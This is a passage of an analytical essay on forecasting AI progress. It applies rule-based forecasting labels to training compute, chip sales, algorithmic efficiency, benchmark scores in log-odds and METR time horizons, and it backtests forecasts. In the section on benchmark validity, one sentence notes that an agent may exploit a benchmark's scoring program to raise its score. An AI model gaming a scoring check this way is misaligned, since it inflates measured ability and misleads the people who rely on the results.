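Changing the spending label from "growth" to "unknown" lowers the forecast by only 13% to 20%, because RBF damps just its long-range model, which has a fifth of the weight in year two (with the blending formula corrected). The uncertainty about the trend is larger, since fourfold annual growth gives 16-fold growth over two years and sixfold gives 36-fold. Armstrong and Collopy also found that labels made little difference at short horizons.

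Over six years, training compute would rise about 20,000-fold with both parts labelled "growth", but about 190-fold with spending labelled "unknown" and M3 damping applied. The growth forecast implies that a training run costing $500 million today would cost $920 billion by then, more than the four large companies will spend on all their capital projects in 2026. The table of labels therefore has "unknown" for training spending at six years.

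Splitting the series makes little difference to the two-year forecast. Labelling the whole series "unknown" under the M3 setting gives 20-fold growth, compared with 22-fold from the parts. At six years the gap is much larger, with 42-fold growth from the whole series and 190-fold from the parts, because the split keeps the full trend in operations per dollar.

Epoch AI has also split training compute into the speed of each chip, which grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips, which grew 1.69-fold, and the length of the run, which grew 1.53-fold. The growth in run length is the least likely to last. If it continued, a run that takes three months now would take seven after two years and over sixteen after four, and newer chips and methods would have overtaken the model by the time the run ended. If run length stopped growing and the other two trends continued, training compute would grow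 only 5.7-fold in two years.

By definition, the three growth rates in this split multiply to give the growth rate of training compute, but the estimates don't match. Their product is 3.6-fold a year, while the direct estimate for training compute was 4.2-fold. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because each rate comes from a slightly different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Analysts should therefore estimate all the parts from the same models.

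### How good are the compute estimates?

The starting value in the forecast is less certain than any of the labels. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

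If a forecaster wants the compute of a typical leading model and starts from 10²⁶ instead of 5 × 10²⁶, the two-year "growth" forecast drops fivefold, from 1.4 × 10²⁸ to 2.7 × 10²⁷. Switching the label from "growth" to "unknown" changes the forecast far less.

The date of the starting value is another problem. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so a two-year forecast from that point is for July 2027. Someone who believes training compute kept growing fivefold a year would put the largest run in December 2026 at about 5 × 10²⁷, while someone who believes nobody has trained a larger model would still use 5 × 10²⁶. Their forecasts for December 2028 would differ tenfold even if they agreed on every label.

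If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the estimated level is too high but the growth rate is correct. If that factor has grown over time, the estimated growth rate is also too high. This could have happened if, for example, they assumed that each new Claude model needed more compute because it was more capable. Kaplan's statement raises this possibility for one developer, but it does not give a corrected trend for the industry.

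The definition of training compute has also changed. Epoch AI notes that pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, once made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Developers now also use substantial compute for later training in reasoning, synthetic data generation, and distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another. A series that omits these uses can level off while developers' total compute use keeps rising.

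Estimates of chip sales are better, because Nvidia and other companies publish revenue and some shipment figures, but most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals still span a factor of about two. If the errors in two successive years were independent, the true rise behind a measured 2.5-fold rise could be anywhere from 1.4-fold to 4.4-fold. The errors are probably not independent, because Epoch AI uses much the same methods each year, and errors that repeat cancel out of the growth rate.

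### Algorithmic efficiency as a separate series

Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and colleagues put scores from many benchmarks on one scale to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. They estimate a reduction of about sixfold a year, so a result requiring 6 × 10²⁵ operations one year would require about 10²⁵ the next.

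Researchers have to infer this efficiency series from what models can do and how much compute went into them, so overestimating compute makes them underestimate efficiency. If outsiders believe that a model used 3 × 10²⁶ operations when it used 10²⁶, they will mistake a threefold gain from better methods for the effect of extra compute. This is consistent with Kaplan's correction, in which he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years.

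The errors cancel if the forecaster multiplies compute by efficiency, because one is too high by the same factor that the other is too low. On the published trends, the product grows about 30-fold a year. The product is more reliable than either trend alone, provided that both trends come from the same set of compute estimates. If the forecaster combined Epoch AI's compute trend with an efficiency trend based on other figures, the errors would no longer be sure to cancel.

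"Growth" is the obvious label for efficiency, because researchers rarely forget a better method. The rate is much harder to judge, because more researchers and better AI tools should speed progress up, while the easiest improvements may already be gone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the estimate is evidence of a strong force but useless as a trend to extrapolate.

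Efficiency also affects the other series. A developer who needs less compute for the same result can train a smaller model or use the saving to train a better one. Gurbaxani and Mendelson made a similar point about price: a fall in price can raise spending if buyers respond strongly enough. So far developers have mostly expanded their use of compute, so higher efficiency is not a reason to label compute "decay".

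### Power, debt and deliberate delay

A force can slow a series sharply without changing its label, as a shortage of electricity could for AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the demand of New York State. Developers who cannot get enough power will build more slowly, but they are unlikely to switch off what they have. The label for capacity therefore stays "growth", and the analyst has to lower the trend by other means.

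A power shortage might not show up in the chip data at first. Epoch AI counts chips that sellers have delivered, whether or not a data centre is running them, so deliveries could keep rising for a while as chips waited for a power connection. An analyst interested in usable computation should also watch the data centres, although Epoch AI's database of sites covered only 26% of global capacity in March 2026.

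Finance is more likely to change a label, because lenders can refuse to fund the next project. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread. Borrowing on this scale keeps spending growing today, but makes a sudden fall more likely if AI earns less than lenders expect.

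The fall in share prices adds to this risk. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026) reported that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026) reported that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had a record fall after its October results, which cut the company's value by nearly $500 billion. Alphabet kept its spending plans even though growth in its advertising business had slowed.

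In 2023 a fall in share prices like this would have had little direct effect on capital spending, because the companies could pay for it with cash from their operations. Now that some of them need outside money, lower share prices and more expensive loans matter more. Even so, October's guidance had barely changed, and a two-month fall in share prices is weak evidence about the next two years. The label for capital spending should change to "unknown" if several of the large companies plan to spend less in 2027 than in 2026.

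A slump in spending would leave developers with less money, but chipmakers with unsold stock might cut prices, so each dollar would buy more computation. A forecast that kept both old trends would then be too high for spending and too low for operations per dollar, and the errors would partly cancel in the forecast of training compute.

Developers can also choose to wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If every developer did the same once, the fivefold trend would move six weeks later, and the largest run on any date would be about 17% smaller. That is about the same effect as switching the spending label to "unknown" at two years.

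A single delay therefore leaves the growth label in place. Repeated delays, or a binding agreement to limit training runs, would be a reason to change the label for training compute to "unknown". The label for chip sales might not change, because developers could use the same chips to serve customers.

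## Labelling AI benchmark series

AI developers buy compute to get more capable models, and they mostly measure capability with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and forecasters usually track the best score any model has achieved so far.

More compute, better training methods and competition between developers all push this record up, so the label is "growth". A record cannot fall, so the label is correct by definition, as it is for the total number of chips sold, and the contrary-series rule never applies. Choosing the functional form is harder than choosing the label.

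### Scores that stop at 100%

Armstrong, Adya and Collopy list "bounded" among 28 features of a series, with percentages as an example, but they acknowledge giving little thought to procedures for such data. Rule-based forecasting offers an additive trend and a multiplicative one, and a rising trend of either kind eventually passes 100%.

The Remote Labor Index shows how much the form can matter. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

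One scale that respects the limit is log-odds. The odds are the score divided by what remains, so a score of 20% has odds of 20/80, or 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are −2.2 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%, and they have no upper or lower limit. A forecaster can extend a straight line in log-odds and then convert back:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

On this scale, going from 10% to 20%, from 40% to 60% and from 80% to 90% are equal steps, because each multiplies the odds by 2.25.

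The Remote Labor Index rose by 3.31 in log-odds over 13 months, from −3.66 to −0.35. The table shows this change on four scales.

| Scale | December 2027 | January 2029 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points (+38.8) | 80% | 119% |
| Ratio of scores (× 16.5) | 682% | 11,271% |
| Ratio of failure rates (× 0.60) | 65% | 79% |
| Log-odds (+3.31) | 95% | 99.8% |

The growth label fits every row, but it affects the forecasts far less than the choice of scale does. Switching it to "unknown" would lower the first log-odds forecast only from 95% to 94%, and the first forecast in points from 80% to 78%.

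These figures illustrate the choice of scale and are not forecasts. Any two points lie on a straight line on every scale, so they give no evidence about which scale is right or how much scores vary by chance. The scale also affects how impressive the latest result looks. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise from there to 41.3% is just over half of the total rise when measured in percentage points, but only 29% when measured in log-odds.

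The real ceiling may also be below 100%. Some tasks may have faulty answer keys, and people comparing two good pieces of work will sometimes prefer the professional's. If the ceiling were 90%, the forecaster would use score/(90 − score) as the odds, and the forecast for December 2027 would drop from 95% to 87%.

### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no ceiling, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

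Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, which take a skilled person anywhere from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled people in more than 800 attempts, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted this curve:

log-odds of success = β × (log of the model's horizon − log of the task's length)

When a task is as long as the model's horizon, the log-odds of success are 0, which is a 50% chance. The constant β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. Each doubling of the horizon then adds about 0.6 to the log-odds on any task. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would reach 17%, 27%, 40%, 55%, 69% and 80% over six doublings.

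This is a good argument for forecasting bounded scores in log-odds. If horizons double at a steady rate, the log-odds of success on a given task rise in a straight line. But a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so its average score follows a flatter curve.

### A forecast from March 2025

The time-horizon series is long enough for a rough backtest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the first version of the same study, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. It reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend may have accelerated in 2024.

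The newest figures are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours.

March 2025 to November 2026 is 20 months. At one doubling every seven months, that is 2.86 doublings, or 7.2-fold growth, so the forecast with a growth label is 6.0 hours. The table compares this forecast with those from other treatments. The "unknown" rows use RBF's weights and damping for 1.67 years ahead. The last two columns give each forecast's RAE, first with errors in logarithms, then in hours.

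| Treatment | Forecast | RAE, logarithms | RAE, hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change (random walk) | 50 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.9 a year | 4.6 hours | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Unknown, M3 damping | 5.3 hours | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Unknown, 1992 damping | 5.4 hours | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Growth, seven-month doubling | 6.0 hours | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Growth, mostly recent trend | 13 hours | 0.29 | 0.69 |
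| Outcome | About 40 hours | | |

Every forecast was much too low, and the less cautious ones did better. The label made little difference. "Unknown" gives 5.3 or 5.4 hours, and "growth" gives 6.0. The estimate of the trend mattered more. Kwa and colleagues later put the doubling time for 2024 models at 143 days. If that figure is used for the recent trend, RBF's starting weights for the short-range trend give a forecast of 13 hours, and the recent trend alone gives 16.

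Statistical uncertainty about the long-run trend does not explain the miss. Kwa and colleagues' 95% interval for the doubling time is 166 to 240 days, and even a doubling time of 166 days gives a forecast of less than 11 hours.

The gap was visible well before the end.

| Date and model | Growth forecast | Measured horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 hours | About 5 hours |
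| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 hours | About 12 hours |
| November 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 6.0 hours | About 40 hours |

The GPT-5 figure comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the two Claude figures from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast provides a second test, from a later starting point. In January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra estimated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because the faster recent trend might continue, and her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. By November, GPT-6 Astra had roughly reached that 80th percentile. Starting from newer data greatly reduced the error, but her median was still too low.

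The rise from 50 minutes to 40 hours means that horizons doubled every 3.6 months on average, the same rate Faisal reports for recent models. Kwa and colleagues had projected that horizons would pass a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the 3.6-month doubling continued, that would happen around July 2027. A forecaster who has seen the trend speed up should also allow for it slowing down.

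### Uncertain levels, steadier growth rates

The exact horizons are much less certain than the doubling times. Published horizons for OpenAI's o3 include 92 minutes in tdo's post and 110 minutes in Kwa and colleagues' paper. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes this width to the task suite, which had few tasks left that could distinguish between strong models.

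METR has been open about this problem, and the full title of the November update includes the claim that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build "much longer tasks" (METR, 2026). The first extended suite, Time Horizon 1.1, still had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the suite's 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

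*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor cancels out of the growth rate, so it has little effect on a forecast of how many times longer the horizon will become. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, but this has not been tested.

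The same proportional increase in task length may also not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

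This matters for the backtest because 3.9 of the about 10.6 doublings from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes fall in the easy stretch. An analyst who knew this in March 2025 would have had a good reason to expect growth to slow, but it sped up.

### Fewer than eight observations

Most AI benchmarks are too new for RBF. In an unpublished analysis of annual product sales, Armstrong, Adya and Collopy found it difficult to improve on the simple rule of using the random walk if there are fewer than eight observations.

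That rule would have done badly on the AI series here. In October 2025 it would have kept the forecast for the Remote Labor Index at 2.5%. Kwa and colleagues had 12 leading models but only seven years of data, 2019 to 2025, so the rule applies to the METR horizon only if the analyst counts calendar years rather than models. In that case it would have kept the forecast at 50 minutes, too low by a factor of 48.

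A simple calculation shows why the rule can suit sales but fail here. Suppose a series has a steady trend of τ per period, and each observation has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Extending the line through the last two observations to the next period gives a mean squared error of 6σ², while the no-change forecast gives τ² + 2σ². Extrapolation is therefore better when τ exceeds 2σ. With a line fitted to three observations, the threshold falls to about 1.2σ, and with four, to about 0.7σ.

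If sales of a mature product grow by 3% a year but stray 10% from their trend, a forecaster with only two or three observations should ignore the trend. The Remote Labor Index, by contrast, rose by 3.31 in log-odds. The no-change forecast would be better only if the typical error in a score exceeded 1.66 on the same scale, which is unlikely, since an error that large could turn a true score of 2.5% into 0.5% or 12%.

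But the algebra assumes that the trend continues, and a short series contains little evidence about whether it will. For a new AI benchmark, the random walk is more useful as a standard to beat than as the forecast. A damped trend in log-odds is a reasonable starting point. With φ = 0.9, it gives 93% for the Remote Labor Index in December 2027, so the damping hardly matters over a single step.

### Forecasts that were too slow

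People who studied AI closely also underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025, with the outcomes. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of programming problems.

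| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast for end of 2026 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR 80% horizon | Most of the panel | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| METR 80% horizon | Todd | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion a year | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |

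Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Benjamin Todd gives two reasons for his misses, and both correspond to choices in RBF. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or progress would return to the older, slower rate. His forecasts often fell halfway between the two, much as an average of the basic and recent trends would.

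He had also not fully appreciated that, if progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Log-odds are nearly logarithmic for low scores, so these rises are similar in log-odds too, at 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

The scale explains only part of the FrontierMath miss, because Todd's forecast trend was much too shallow even in log-odds. He also forecast 97% for 2030. If both forecasts refer to the end of the year, they imply a gain of about 1.06 in log-odds per year. The actual rise from 40% to 94% was a gain of 3.16 in about nine months, which would have taken three years at his pace.

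Some questions had no series to label. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. RBF could not have helped, because the past data would have been all zeros.

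The boldest forecast is not always the best. Todd's examples all come from the same 18 months, when progress stayed on the faster trend, so they are closer to one observation than to a dozen. The scenario *AI 2027* assumed that progress would keep accelerating, and it predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%, using data up to July 2026.

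Such percentages also depend on the scale. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a software benchmark, by the end of August 2025. The best score was about 64% when the scenario came out and had since risen to only 75%. This rise is 52% of the predicted gain when measured in percentage points, but 45% when measured in log-odds.

### Which benchmarks forecasters see

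The benchmarks people discuss are not a fair sample of AI abilities. Kwa and colleagues point out that researchers often build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, exclude questions that the best models of the time could answer.

This filtering can make scores rise even when the model hasn't improved. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the makers keep only the roughly 700 it gets wrong, its official starting score is zero, but it would get about 30% of them right on a second attempt. Part of the first rise on such a benchmark is therefore a return to the model's true level, and an analyst should be wary of a trend that starts from the filtered score.

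Researchers replace a benchmark once the best models approach its ceiling, and benchmarks on which nobody makes progress attract little attention. A list of the benchmarks in use today therefore contains mostly series with rising scores, which makes a growth label look good and a no-change (random walk) forecast look poor. The no-change forecast would do better if the list also included saturated and stalled benchmarks.

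A score can also rise without an improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Developers may train on material that resembles the test, the questions may leak into training data, or an agent may find a way to exploit the scoring program. "Growth" is still the right label for the score, but it may not be right for the ability, so the analyst needs to decide which to forecast.

Kwa and colleagues ran a small check on code changes from their own organisation, which models could not have seen in training. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times. A horizon of 40 hours therefore means 40 hours of work for a skilled newcomer, and perhaps only a few hours for somebody who knows the project.

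Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tasks a program can mark as right or wrong are tidier than real work. He compares data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use with an extrapolation of METR's 80% horizon from other benchmark scores. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times that for Google (about 9 minutes).

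The extrapolation seems too high. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon is 7 to 10 hours. That is still at least 33 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Part of the gap could exist because a company's own staff, who know the work, need less time for a task than METR's outsiders would. Ramez Naam also discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would limit the 80% horizon however capable the model was.

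He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, found similar trends on their tidier and messier tasks, though both were benchmark tasks. Four months of data from one company are not enough to resolve this disagreement. A forecaster interested in AI's effect on office work should extrapolate a series that measures that work, if one exists, because the 3.6-month doubling on METR's tasks may not apply to it.

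### How to test the labels

Nobody can run a clean test of labels on the series from 2025 and 2026, because anyone labelling them today knows how they turned out. A forecaster could start one now:

1. Choose the series by a rule set in advance, such as every benchmark that one organisation is tracking on a given date. Keep the ones that later stall or fill up.
2. Use the best score among each half-year's new models instead of the all-time record. This series can fall, so labels other than "growth" become possible.
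3. Write down the scale, the ceiling and the forecast horizon. Log-odds suit percentages, and ordinary logarithms suit unbounded measures such as time horizons.
4. Ask at least two people who know the subject to label each series from its name and definition, without seeing a plot. Date every label, and note which event would change it.
5. Save the data as they stand on that date. Organisations revise old figures, and a revised history can contain information that nobody had at the time.
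6. Make one set of forecasts with the labels and another with "growth" for every series. Add three standards of comparison: no change, the undamped trend, and a damped trend with φ fixed in advance. Use the same scale and the same estimate of the trend throughout, so that only the treatment differs.
7. Compare the forecasts with data that arrive after the labels' date, then move the starting point forward six months and repeat. For a quicker trial on older series, withhold the latest observations and find labellers who do not know them.
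8. Calculate RAEs on the scale chosen in step 3, limit them to between 0.01 and 10, and take the geometric mean within each series before averaging across series. The choice of scale affects the verdict. In the METR backtest, the growth forecast halved the no-change error in logarithms but reduced it by only 13% in hours.
9. Stop scoring a percentage series once its starting score passes a limit such as 95%. After that, the no-change error is too small to divide by.
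10. Judge the result by the number of unrelated series, not the number of forecasts. Twenty coding benchmarks that rise together when a new model comes out are weak evidence. The labels are worth the effort if they beat both "growth" for every series and the damped trend.
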